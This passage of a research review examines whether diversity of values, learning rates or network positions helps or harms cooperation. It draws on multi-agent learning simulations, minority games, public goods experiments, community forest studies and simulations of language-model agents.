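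The standard deviation of angles within the mixed populations ranged from 5.6° to 11.3°. In the harvesting game, a wider spread was associated with a slightly higher median reward, but only where the average angle was already high. There was no significant effect of this kind in the river game. In both games, the highest median rewards occurred in populations with high average angles. Because the spreads were narrow, the mixed populations averaging 75° consisted mostly of agents with strong concern for others, so the results provide little evidence about groups that combine altruists with egoists.

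Differences within a group did lead to some division of labour. In one harvesting population with an average angle of 75°, agents with higher angles were more likely to leave a patch's last apple and kept further from the others, which stops several agents from stripping a patch together. In a river population with the same average, agents with higher angles cleaned more, and went to clean while they could still see apples to pick. McKee and colleagues measured all this after training had levelled off, and didn't test whether restraint would survive if a selfish newcomer replaced one of the agents.

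### Learning from mixed company

Three years later, Madhushani and colleagues studied what a newcomer learns from a mixed group. They trained four agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° on three two-player games, and added a fifth at 90° for a five-player game about eating mushrooms. The comparison groups were entirely selfish, with an average angle of 0°, while the mixed groups averaged 30° with four agents and 42° with five. Any difference between the mixed and selfish groups could therefore be due to the higher average rather than the diversity.

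The selfish agents learned to behave much alike, while the agents in the mixed group behaved differently from one another. The researchers then stopped both groups from learning further, trained a new selfish agent against each, and tested the new agents with unfamiliar partners.

In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both cooperate. A player who plays safe always gets 2, and one who cooperates alone gets 0. Both cooperating and both playing safe are equilibria. The selfish agents learned to play safe, so a newcomer that trained with them learned to play safe with everybody. The newcomer from the mixed group had met both cooperators and agents that played safe. It learned to cooperate with cooperators and tended to play safe with the rest, so it could reach the better equilibrium whenever its partner was willing to cooperate.

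The gain was small. On a scale where 0 is the worst score of any agent tested and 1 is the best, the newcomer from the mixed group scored 0.88 in the stag hunt and the one from the selfish group scored 0.86. The newcomer from the mixed group was also ahead by 0.01 in the mushroom game, but it was behind by about 0.05 in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, and by 0.04 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mixed agents chose whether to cooperate regardless of what their partner did, so the newcomer's best reply was always to refuse to cooperate. These scores are averages over three training runs and measure how well an agent does with strangers. The study did not measure whether a mixed group is more stable.

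Both ways of using the angle require an agent to know the other agents' rewards. Agents that work for different owners may not have that information. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies cooperation among agents that can't observe one another's rewards.

### Moral rewards and the choice of partner

An angle describes how much an agent cares about others, but agents may also follow rules or care about their own conduct. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, gave their agents nine kinds of reward. A selfish agent learned from its own payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The other eight came in opposed pairs:

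| What the reward depends on | Pro-social agent | Anti-social agent |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's total payoff | Utilitarian: wants it high | Anti-utilitarian: wants it low |
| Defecting against a partner who cooperated last time | Deontological: loses reward for it | Malicious deontological: gains reward for it |
| How equal the two payoffs are | Equality: wants them equal | Inequality: wants them unequal |
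| The agent's own move | Kindness: gains by cooperating | Aggression: gains by defecting |

If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In every episode, each of the 16 agents looked at what the others had done last, picked one of them as a partner, and played one round.

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) showed in earlier simulations that purely selfish learners can learn to cooperate when they are free to pick their partners. Selfish agents prefer cooperative partners, so an agent that wants to be picked has a reason to cooperate.

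Tennant and colleagues built nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one agent of every other type. They ran each population 20 times for 30,000 episodes:

| Majority type | Cooperation by the end |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian, or kindness | About 70% |
| Deontological | About 60% |
| Equality, or inequality | Lower than in the populations above |
| Anti-utilitarian | The lowest of all nine |

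Cooperation reached 70% in the two best populations. It rose slowly and then held in the one with a utilitarian majority. In the one with a majority of kindness agents, it rose early, fell back to about 60% around episode 9,000, and then recovered. The kindness agents had defected more for a time, before many of the players learned to avoid defectors.

The deontological agents were the most exploited. They cooperated nearly every time, but they preferred anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, who defected against them every time. This preference follows from their reward. A deontological agent loses reward only if it defects against a partner who has just cooperated, and the surest way to avoid that is to choose partners who never cooperate. These agents had the lowest payoffs of any type, but the pattern lasted because they scored well by their own standard, which gave them no incentive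 to change.

Other types exploited kindness agents too, and pro-social agents generally earned less from the game than selfish and anti-social ones. This didn't affect their survival because the populations were fixed, but it would if users copied the settings of the agents with the highest payoffs.

Selfish agents mostly learned to defect, except in the population with an equality majority, where they cooperated nearly 40% of the time. Equality agents get the same reward when both players defect as when both cooperate, so they never learned to cooperate fully, and cooperation fluctuated the most in the population where they were the majority. Anti-utilitarians settled faster than utilitarians. When anti-utilitarians were the majority, both players in most pairs defected and got 1 point each, so outcomes were stable and equal but low-scoring.

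These results are about which values are prevalent. All nine populations are equally diverse, with eight agents of one type and one agent of each of eight other types, so two randomly chosen agents are of different types 77% of the time. Tennant and colleagues included no uniform populations, so we can't tell from their results what diversity itself did. It may have done harm. A population made up only of deontological agents would have contained no aggressors to pick. Also, the purely selfish learners in the earlier simulations came to cooperate, while selfish learners with a mixed set of partners mostly didn't, perhaps because some of those partners had no preference for cooperators. This second comparison, however, is between separate studies with similar but not identical designs.

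### Avoiding the crowd

In the games so far, an agent's partners were better off if it cooperated. Crowding problems are different, because each agent does best by going where the others don't. In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur described an example that became known as the El Farol bar problem. Each person decides separately whether to go to the bar on a given night, and the night is enjoyable only if no more than 60% of them go. Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because they will all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay at home if they expect a crowd.

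Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, simplified this into the minority game. An odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side each get a point. With 101 agents, at most 50 can win. If 100 crowd onto one side, only 1 wins. When the numbers on each side swing widely (high volatility), fewer agents win than could have.

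The agents know only which side won in each of the last few rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible recent history. If agents remember three rounds, there are eight possible histories and therefore 2⁸ = 256 strategies. Each agent draws a few strategies at random and keeps them throughout. It tracks how well each would have performed so far and uses the one with the best record.

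If the agents had the same strategies and the same records, they would all choose the same side every time and nobody would win. Challet and Zhang simulated something close to this by repeatedly replacing the worst player with a copy of the best until the population consisted of clones, and they reported "tremendous waste". When they let each copy swap one of its strategies for a new one, the swings became smaller.

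Agents don't have to be clones for this to happen. Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, traced how it works when agents have two strategies each and there are few strategies to draw from:

1. A particular history comes up. No choice has a better record after that history, so the agents divide almost evenly. Suppose side A gets slightly fewer of them and wins.
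2. Every strategy that picks A after this history gains a point.
3. The history comes up again. Any agent with at least one strategy that picks A now tends to use it. Three-quarters of the agents have one, so about 75% of them crowd onto side A and lose.
4. Every strategy that picks B gains a point. The records are level again, and the next time this history comes up, the agents are back at the first step.

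With 101 agents, the group is typically about 5 agents away from an even split after the first step and about 25 away after the third. With 1,001 agents, the figures are 16 and 250. As the group grows, the random part of the swing shrinks as a share of the group, but the part caused by shared strategies does not.

### Why some variety is better than a lot

Longer memories allow more strategies, so agents are less likely to share one. Savit and colleagues found that with 101 agents, volatility fell as memory lengthened, reaching its lowest point at six rounds, where it was lower than if the agents had tossed coins. As memory lengthened further, volatility slowly rose, returning to the coin-tossing level when memories were very long.

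*Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games* explains the low point by pairing each strategy with its opposite, which makes the reverse choice after every history. The agents using a strategy are a crowd, and those using its opposite are an anticrowd. Their choices cancel out, so only the difference in their numbers affects attendance. For example, a crowd of 40 with an anticrowd of 35 has less effect than a crowd of 15 with no anticrowd.

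| Variety of strategies | Crowds and anticrowds | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Most agents can use a high-scoring strategy, and few use its opposite | Well above coin-tossing |
| Intermediate | Crowds and anticrowds are similar in size and largely cancel | Below coin-tossing |
| Very high | Hardly any agents share a strategy or use opposite ones | About the same as coin-tossing |

Too much variety hurts coordination because the agents' choices become unrelated. In this game, agents coordinate well only when their choices reliably offset one another, which requires some shared structure.

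What counts as "intermediate" depends on the size of the group. *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game* gives the relevant ratio as the number of significantly different strategies divided by the number of strategies the agents hold between them. The number of significantly different strategies is 2 to the power of (memory + 1), so for 101 agents with two strategies each, the ratio is 64/202, or 0.32, with a memory of five rounds and 128/202, or 0.63, with six. *Minority games with finite score memory* puts the boundary between the two regimes at about 0.337. Savit and colleagues found that no agent could win more than half the time below this boundary, but some could above it. The group as a whole therefore did better above the boundary, though its members could do unequally well.

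*Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* argues from extensive simulations that the game's distinctive features don't depend on the agents' memory of events, given the range of strategies open to them. The extra information that a longer memory provides may therefore not explain the improvement. The study that defined the ratio found an exception when the ratio is below about 0.2. Later work has also moved beyond two-sided choices, and *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Collective Dynamics in Competitive, Multi-Agent Populations and Networks* applies the same way of counting to competitive groups more generally.

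The agents in these games share the same goal, to be on the emptier side, but use different strategies. Even a group with identical values could therefore spread out well if its members forecast differently. Agents with very diverse values could still crowd if they forecast alike. For example, a hospital's assistant and a travel agent's assistant might use the same model to predict when a server will be quiet, and both send their requests at that hour. Whether language-model agents crowd in the same way therefore depends on how similarly they reason, and giving them different goals may not help.

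### Different positions in a network

Agents with the same values and available strategies can still occupy different positions in a network. In *Social diversity promotes the emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2008) had each agent play one game centred on itself and one centred on each of its neighbours. An agent with two neighbours therefore played in three games and had three players in its own, compared with eleven of each for an agent with ten neighbours. Tennant and colleagues take the result to show that diversity of neighbourhoods promotes cooperation, even without learning.

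The "social diversity" in that title is the number and size of the games each agent plays, which is closer to a difference in power than a difference in values. This diversity may also fail to promote cooperation among people. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) cites a 2012 experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues titled *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The two games differ, so the experiment doesn't refute the simulation result, but it is a reason for caution in applying that result to people.

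More recent simulations have varied how often agents change their strategies as well as their positions in the network. Meng and colleagues found in 2024 that uneven networks were more favourable to cooperation when agents also differed in how often they updated their strategies.

### Fast and slow learners

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, October 2026) compares groups that have the same average learning speed but different spreads, a comparison that most of the studies of motives do not make for motives. It simulates 2,500 entirely selfish agents that each play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with all the others. An agent's strategy consists of two probabilities. Its reciprocity, p, is its chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and its forgiveness, q, is its chance of cooperating after the other player defected.

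At each step, every agent adjusts p and q in the direction that would raise its own payoff fastest. Its learning rate determines how large the adjustment is. In one population, all the agents have a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, the rates are spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, so they also average 0.2.

The uniform population ends with everyone defecting and earning almost nothing. The varied population settles on a strategy called generous tit-for-tat, in which agents nearly always return cooperation and forgive about half of all defections. Their payoffs are close to the best the group could achieve.

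Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. If the agent cooperates slightly more often, the other player's rate of cooperation changes by that increase times the other player's p − q. The extra cooperation raises the agent's own payoff only if b(p − q) is greater than c. Wolfe and Plotkin set c at half of b, so the other player's p − q has to exceed 0.5. The agents start with random strategies, whose p − q averages zero, so at first they all learn to cooperate less.

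The fast learners quickly lose both reciprocity (p) and forgiveness (q). By the time the slow learners have changed much, their partners almost never cooperate. The slow learners therefore rarely use p, and almost all their losses come from forgiving defectors. They stop forgiving, but those that began with high reciprocity keep most of it. Their p − q is then close to 1, which makes it worthwhile to cooperate with them. If there are enough of them, the other agents learn to cooperate again.

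Wolfe and Plotkin checked this by changing the learning rates once no agent forgave any more. A population that had started with varied rates still reached cooperation when they gave every agent the same low rate, and a population that had started with uniform rates still ended in defection when they gave it varied ones. The rates therefore have to vary early, while there is still some reciprocity to preserve.

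They also tested recovery, which the studies of social value orientation did not. They started populations at generous tit-for-tat and moved a random share of the agents away from it by random amounts, 500 times for each kind of population. Every agent in the varied populations returned to full reciprocity, but none in the uniform populations did. The cooperative outcome isn't stable in the strictest sense, because a small disturbance pushes even a varied population further away before it returns.

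Variation in learning rates did not always lead to cooperation. Under the same conditions, some groups of ten reached cooperation and others did not, while groups of 1,000 almost always reached the same outcome. When the benefit of cooperation was too small relative to what agents gave up for it, no amount of variation was enough. Variation was not necessary either, since a uniform population reached much the same outcome when Wolfe and Plotkin added a little random noise to its learning, although two noisy learners on their own still ended up defecting. The simulated agents also calculate their best adjustment against the entire population at once, whereas real agents could only estimate it from the few others they meet.

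## Experiments and field studies with people

Many people decide how much to give to a shared cause based on what the few others they deal with gave last time, which economists call conditional cooperation. As a result, a few selfish members can wear down a group's cooperation even when most of the group wants it to continue.

### How one free-rider lowers everybody's giving

Suppose four people can each give up to 20 to a shared fund every round. Three of them are matchers, who give 20 in the first round and then the average of what the other three gave in the previous round. If the fourth is also a matcher, all four keep giving 20. If the fourth is a free-rider who gives nothing, each matcher sees contributions of 20, 20 and 0 in the first round and gives 13.3 in the second. The same averaging lowers each matcher's contribution to 8.9 in the third round, 5.9 in the fourth and about 0.5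 in the tenth. Someone who saw only the tenth round would take all four for free-riders.

Even the group of four matchers isn't stable in the sense of recovering from a disturbance. If one of them gives 0 by mistake in a single round, their contributions settle at 15 each and never return to 20.

Replacing a matcher with a free-rider lowers the group's average willingness to match as well as widening its spread. To change only the spread, compare the mixed group with four identical people who each give three-quarters of what the others averaged. If both groups start with the same total, their average contributions are:

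| Round | Three matchers and a free-rider | Four people who match three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 6.3 |

Giving falls in both groups, but it falls faster in the mixed one because the free-rider is a quarter of the group but a third of the other members each matcher sees. In a larger group the two fractions are nearly equal, so the spread has almost no effect. With 75 matchers and 25 free-riders, giving falls by 25.3% a round, compared with 25% in the uniform group. In the fishery, by contrast, the same spread did more damage as the number of boats grew.

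### Preferences and expectations measured separately

Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods*, investigated whether contributions fall because of what people want to do or because of what they expect from others. In their experiment, 140 students in Zurich played in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a common project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each group member. Each student therefore earned 32 tokens if all four gave everything and 20 if nobody gave anything.

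Each student reported their preferences by filling in a table with how much they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. The table then set the contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so students had a financial reason to answer truthfully. Of the students, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free-riders. Another 12% gave more as others gave more up to a point, then cut back. The remaining 10% fitted no pattern.

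The same students also played ten ordinary rounds, and in each round they stated how much they expected the others to give. The researchers reshuffled the groups every round so that nobody could build a relationship with particular partners. Contributions started at an average of 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions, by about 0.6 tokens a round.

Students formed each new expectation by blending their previous one with what the others had just given, with slightly more weight on the previous one. In simulations, Fischbacher and Gächter kept this rule but made every player give exactly what they expected others to give, and giving stayed at about 8. With the students' real preferences, simulated giving fell much as it had in the laboratory. Giving therefore fell because the students, on average, wanted to give somewhat less than others did, rather than because of growing pessimism. Each round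 of slightly lower giving then reduced what everyone expected in the next.

To remove the variation in preferences but keep the average, Fischbacher and Gächter then gave every simulated player the average student's rule, which was to give 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times the others' average contribution. When these identical players expected each round to repeat the last, their contributions fell from 8 tokens to 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1, then leveled off near 1.7. With more realistic expectations, contributions fell more slowly. Under either assumption, they closely followed the contributions of simulated players with the students' varied preferences until the last few rounds, when the identical players' contributions stopped falling and the varied players' contributions continued to fall.

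Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that people's desire to contribute less than others, rather than differences between people, makes cooperation fragile. This is good evidence against blaming diversity for the decline in cooperation, because few studies change the spread of values while holding the average fixed. But the uniform group existed only in a simulation, and the answers in the tables were an imperfect guide to behaviour, with a correlation of 0.39 between how strongly students said they would match others and how strongly they did. Reshuffling also meant that each student met a sample of the whole population, so the setting resembles the group of 100 more than the group of four. People who stay together may respond more strongly to who is in their group.

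### Groups of like-minded people

Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, argues that who is in a group affects how much its members cooperate, because conditional cooperators adapt to the people they are with. Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, had already tested this with 231 first-semester students at St. Gallen. The students first played a single round in groups of three. Each could give up to 20 units, and every unit given paid 0.6 to each member. They didn't know that their choice would affect anything later.

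In the sorted sessions, the experimenters ranked the students by what they had given and put the three highest in one group, the next three in another, and so on. The students learned how the sorting worked and what their new partners had given, then played ten rounds in the same group. In other sessions, the groups were random. The table gives average contributions over the ten rounds. The figures for the lowest third are estimated from the other averages.

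| | Random groups | Sorted groups |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 9.5 | 13.9 |
| Highest third | 14.1 | 18.4 |
| Middle third | 9.7 | 15.0 |
| Lowest third | About 5 | About 8 |

Sorting keeps the population the same and only reduces the differences within each group. The first row therefore comes close to isolating the effect of diversity, and it shows that the less diverse groups gave 46% more. Part of the gain may come from people knowing that they were grouped with others like themselves. Gächter and Thöni cite two studies that suggest sorting helps even when people are unaware of it, and one in which sorting made no difference.

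The rows for thirds are harder to interpret because Gächter and Thöni ranked the sorted groups by what their members gave at the outset, but the random groups by what they gave during the ten rounds. The top random groups therefore include any that happened to do well, so it is impressive that the sorted cooperators beat them. The lowest random groups were selected for giving little, so the sorted low contributors would tend to look better beside them even if sorting had no effect. The difference between these low groups wasn't statistically significant either.

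The low contributors had given an average of 0.8 units in the single round, and Gächter and Thöni predicted that they would give almost nothing once grouped together. Surprisingly, they gave roughly ten times their earlier average for most of the game, then nothing in the final round. Gächter and Thöni suggest that the low contributors saw no cooperators to exploit and realised that they could earn money only by cooperating with one another. Alternatively, each may have suspected that some of the others were disappointed cooperators who would keep giving as long as others did. Under either explanation, they cooperated only while later rounds remained in which they could benefit from it. In the groups of high contributors, the median contribution in the final round was still 20.

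Gächter and Thöni also ran sessions in which members could punish one another after each round, paying 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. Contributions in random groups rose from 9.5 without punishment to 16.4 with it. The sorted high contributors hardly used punishment and gave as much as they had without it. The sorted low contributors punished more than the other sorted groups but still gave only 8.8, compared with 14.1 in the least cooperative third of the random groups.

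Grouping people with others like themselves raised contributions when there was no punishment, but these figures imply that it no longer did so overall once punishment was allowed. Even if the other two-thirds of the sorted groups had given the full 20 in every round, the sorted groups would have averaged 16.3, slightly less than the random ones. This is probably because willing contributors in mixed groups could now discipline free-riders, while groups made up of free-riders had no willing contributors to do so. The effect of diversity in this experiment therefore depended on the rules, which is also the main finding of research on real commons.

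### Forests with many kinds of user

In *The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action* (2001), Varughese and Ostrom studied 18 groups of villagers who manage forests in the hills of Nepal for firewood, fodder and timber. They compared each group's level of collective activity with its members' differences in wealth, caste and ethnicity, and distance from the forest. These differences did not strongly predict the level of collective activity. Varughese and Ostrom describe heterogeneity as a challenge that well-designed rules can overcome, provided that the people who control the group's decisions stand to gain from writing them.

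Varughese's (1999) doctoral thesis on 18 sites, *Villagers, Bureaucrats, and Forests in Nepal*, reached a similar conclusion. Differences among users made it harder to stop people free-riding, but they didn't determine whether a group succeeded. Groups whose members dealt with one another deliberately and over a long time were more active. Changes in the forest's condition were strongly associated with local collective action and only weakly with population growth. *Institutions and collective action*, another study of Nepalese forests, measured economic and social inequality and also found no clear effect on cooperation.

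The Nepalese evidence shows that diverse groups aren't bound to fail, but a sample of 18 groups can't rule out a moderate effect. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be distinguishable from zero by the usual standard, so diversity could still make failure somewhat more likely.

In *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action* (2004), Poteete and Ostrom reviewed more of this research, by a network of researchers who use common methods to study forests in many countries. They found that some kinds of heterogeneity do not harm some kinds of collective action. They attributed part of the disagreement in the field to researchers using "heterogeneity" to mean different things, and part to effects that rise and fall as heterogeneity increases. In their account, rules can compensate for differences between group members and can also change how large those differences are.

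A rule that compensates for differences between households might let those far from the forest patrol it less often and take less wood, so that each household has a reason to follow the rule even though they still want different things. Institutions may also shape what people want, which makes research on values harder to interpret. *When 'Community' Is Not Enough*, a study of community forests in southern Indiana, found that different institutions shaped what members wanted, and that this led to different levels of community stability and different forest conditions. If institutions shape values, a survey that finds shared values among the users of a well-run forest may be measuring a result of good management, but it could easily be misread as evidence that shared values caused the good management.

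### Evidence that differences do harm

*Heterogeneity and Common Pool Resources* examines 54 forest communities in Himachal Pradesh, in northern India, three times as many as in the Nepalese study. It separates differences in wealth, social identity and how much members have at stake in the forest, and finds that each may significantly affect cooperation, though not in a simple or linear way. Very large differences in wealth can reduce cooperation. Communities with members from more than one caste could still cooperate.

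The study also found less cooperation where ability and incentive diverged, as when the households that most need the forest have the least time or money to spend on it. Such a household is like a country with a high stake in the climate and no money for side payments. How strongly members' values differ may matter less than whether those who care most have the means to act.

A forest can also be well kept but unfairly governed. In eight forest user groups in Nepal's middle hills, International Forestry Resources and Institutions' *Social inequality and collective action* (2008) finds that households from lower castes were less likely to win election to decision-making bodies, while local elites had an advantage. Varughese and Ostrom's condition for overcoming heterogeneity is that the people in control should benefit from better rules, but those people can write rules that favour themselves.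 A forest might then stay healthy for decades while the households that need it most have little say in its use. This would count as a success if judged by collective activity or tree cover.

Most of these differences are in wealth, caste or location rather than values. A difference in interest in the resource is closer to a difference in values, but a household may use more firewood because it has no other fuel, not because it cares less about trees. The forest studies show that rules can keep a group together when its members differ in many ways, but they provide only indirect evidence about groups whose members want different things.

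### Different tastes or weaker sanctions

Many studies have found that ethnically diverse communities provide fewer public goods, such as drains and schools. One common explanation is that people in these communities want different things, which makes it hard to agree on what to build. But people might also care less about neighbours from other groups, find it harder to work with them, or be less able to hold them to account. Comparing diverse towns with uniform ones can't separate these explanations, because they all predict fewer public goods in diverse towns.

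Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues tested each explanation separately in *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?* (2007), using 300 people recruited at random from a slum neighbourhood of Kampala, Uganda. To test whether shared tastes explain cooperation within ethnic groups, they asked people which public services they wanted most. They found no evidence that members of the same group agreed with one another more than with outsiders.

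Players divided money between themselves and others in a game designed to test whether they cared more about members of their own ethnic group. When they gave anonymously, they were no more generous to their own group than to outsiders. When recipients could see who had given what, some players who had been selfish in private favoured their own group. These players seem to have expected their own group, but not outsiders, to hold them to a norm of sharing. In another game, players had to track down strangers in the city, and they were more successful when the stranger belonged to their own group. That matters because people can't easily sanction someone they can't find. There was only weak evidence that members of the same ethnic group work together more productively.

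Habyarimana and colleagues conclude that people from the same group cooperated because they expected cooperation from one another and could enforce it. A diverse group may therefore be unstable for reasons other than differences in values. People in the neighbourhood already had overlapping wants for services, so making those wants identical would have changed little. A way to identify people from any group who broke agreements would have helped more.

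The same attribution problem arises with AI agents. Suppose agents from two companies stop cooperating over a shared server. Their values may conflict, or each may be unable to trace the other's owner and complain. Giving the agents identical values would fix only the first problem. But if the experimenter did this by moving every agent to one company's model, all the agents would answer to the same owner, so identical values might also appear to fix the second.

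The Kampala results don't show that differences in values are harmless. The researchers found that ethnic groups in one neighbourhood had similar tastes, so we can learn little from the experiment about the effects of different tastes. People who disagreed about what to build might have failed to build anything, however good their sanctions were. The games also involved small sums and strangers, while decisions about a drain involve neighbours who will go on living beside it.

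### Whether language models behave like people

The arithmetic of the matching example applies to anything that follows the matching rule, including software, but language-model agents may or may not follow such a rule. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the same game. The human results came from the 2012 experiment mentioned earlier, in which uneven networks did not promote cooperation.

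Each agent occupied a place in a network and chose in every round whether to cooperate with all its neighbours or defect against all of them. Two neighbours who both cooperated got 7 points each. A defector got 10 points from a neighbour who cooperated, and no agent got anything from a neighbour who defected. One network was a grid of 625 places with four neighbours each, and the other was an uneven network of 604 places with 2 to 16 neighbours each. Before each choice, an agent saw what its neighbours had done in the previous round and how many points they had earned. The prompts called the two options green and brown to make a model less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma and repeat what its training data said about it.

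Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the grid. Cooperation levels varied widely between models, and versions of a model with part of their alignment training removed behaved differently from the originals. The researchers used a version of Llama 4 for the rest of the work because its results were closest to the human ones. In the reshuffled settings below, the connections between agents changed every round. The spread is the standard deviation of individuals' cooperation rates.

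| Setting | People: average | People: spread | Agents: average | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 37% | 17 points | 29% | 7 points |
| Uneven network | 41% | 16 points | 31% | 15 points |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29% | 21 points | 24% | 5 points |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 32% | 21 points | 36% | 9 points |

As a group, the agents behaved somewhat like people. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then steadied, and on fixed networks it was similar whether the network was even or uneven. The agents matched people on the grid partly because the researchers had picked the best of nine models for that match. The other settings are a fairer test, and in those the agents' averages differed from the human ones by 4 to 9 points.

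In three of the four settings, the agents differed from one another much less than people did. Much of the spread among agents could be chance. Over 50 rounds, identical agents that each cooperated at random 29% of the time would have a spread of about 6 points, close to the 7 points observed on the grid. The wider spread on the uneven network may come partly from the agents' positions, since an agent with 16 neighbours faces a different situation from one with 2. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared the human results with a population of identical random players that cooperated at the average human rate. On the uneven network and the reshuffled grid, the random players reproduced the human distribution better than the language models did.

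The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly in a straight line with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and the line differed depending on whether they had cooperated or defected themselves. The agents' chance often changed more steeply and not in a straight line. After an agent on the grid had cooperated, its chance of cooperating again typically differed from a person's in the same situation by about 40 percentage points. After it had defected, having more cooperative neighbours shifted its chance of cooperating in the opposite direction from a person's.

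Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried several ways to make the population of agents behave more like people. The results changed little when they varied the randomness of each agent's answers, told agents that they were students, or gave them a gender. When they replaced a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random, cooperation on the fixed networks rose and fell more like it did among people, but the remaining agents still did not respond to their neighbours as people did.

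This limits what the experiments with people can predict about AI agents. Fischbacher and Gächter's explanation of the decline depends on how people respond to what others give, which is where the models differ. Similar curves for the whole group can have different causes, and a remedy that works on one population may fail on the other. For example, an operator who adds steady cooperators to a group of AI agents can't assume that the rest will match them as conditional cooperators would. The field studies may transfer better, because a rule that changes what each agent gains or loses doesn't require the agents to share human motives, only to respond sensibly to incentives, though some of the simulated farmers on the Amu Darya failed to do so.

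Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared the models with one human experiment, used one basic form of prompt and tested only open-weight models, so newer or larger systems may behave differently. They also gave every agent in a run the same model and the same goal of earning points. One would expect a narrow spread from such a population, and the experiment can't show whether agents with deliberately different values would behave more like a mixed group of people.

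## Experiments that set the values of language-model agents

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues gave all their agents the same goal. Other researchers use prompts to give language-model agents different values, then observe how the group behaves. These experiments can test the effects of value diversity more directly than experiments with people can, because an experimenter can't rewrite a person's values between rounds. But few of them change the spread of values while keeping the average constant.

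### Groups that write their own rules

In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked groups of agents to draft rules for themselves. Every agent ran on the same model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, so they differed in values but not in ability.

The researchers used stories to give each agent its values, rather than just telling it what it valued. They wrote 84 ethical dilemmas, such as a choice between honesty and loyalty, and had a language model write stories about them that each reflected one of Schwartz's values. A second model removed the implausible stories. Each agent then read its stories and described the values it found in them. Some agents had one value, and others had two that are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, such as achievement and power.

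The groups had 4, 10 or 30 agents. For 25 rounds, the agents invited one another to talk in pairs about anything they liked. Each agent then proposed two rules for the community. The researchers sorted the rules by the political philosopher whose ideas they most resembled: Rousseau for consensus and inclusion, Locke for individual rights and fair procedure, and Hobbes for order and hierarchy.

When the agents had no assigned values, nearly 90% of their rules were Rousseauian. With assigned values, 80.3% were Rousseauian and 15.7% were Lockean. In a group of 30 agents, which writes 60 rules, that is a drop of about six Rousseauian rules. The comparison is between agents with assigned values and agents without them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. A group made up entirely of power-seekers might also have written fewer Rousseauian rules.

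Huang and colleagues also ran a better comparison, between four kinds of uniform group, one for each quarter of Schwartz's circle, and balanced groups that drew on all four quarters. Taken together, the uniform groups hold roughly the same mix of values as a balanced group, so the two conditions differ only in how agents are sorted, as when Gächter and Thöni grouped like-minded students. Huang and colleagues report that the balanced groups scored highest on a combined measure of conversation, rule quality and resilience, and that the groups without set values scored lowest. The paper's text gives no scores for this comparison and refers to charts in a separate file.

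The abstract also claims that "extreme heterogeneity induces instability", but the results don't support this. Scores rose from agents with no values to uniform groups to balanced ones, though the gains got smaller towards the end, and the paper reports no measurement of instability at any level of diversity. The agents also never had to live under their rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether a diverse group would keep them.

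The pattern of conversations may be more useful. Agents with a single value mostly talked to others like themselves and formed tight clusters with few links between them. Agents with two values had something in common with more than one cluster and connected them. This resembles Miller's argument about crossing disagreements, because the way values combined within each agent affected whether the group split into camps.

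### A community that can starve

*Human Values Matter*, by Zhang and colleagues, simulates a community called CIVA that starts with 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o. Each resident begins with 7 to 9 units of resources, uses about one a day, and dies if it runs out.

Residents earn resources at three workplaces. They can also explore, do nothing, or pay to create a new resident. They can give each other gifts, attack each other, or propose merging two workplaces. They send messages before acting and remember the last three days.

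A workplace with n workers and a maximum output of C produces

C / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

units a day, which its workers share equally. For a workplace with a maximum of 10, this gives:

| Workers | Total output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 9.4 | 0.62 |

Zhang and colleagues intended this curve to make enough residents gather to get a workplace going without overcrowding it. But with the numbers they chose, each worker's share falls with every arrival, even while total output is rising quickly.

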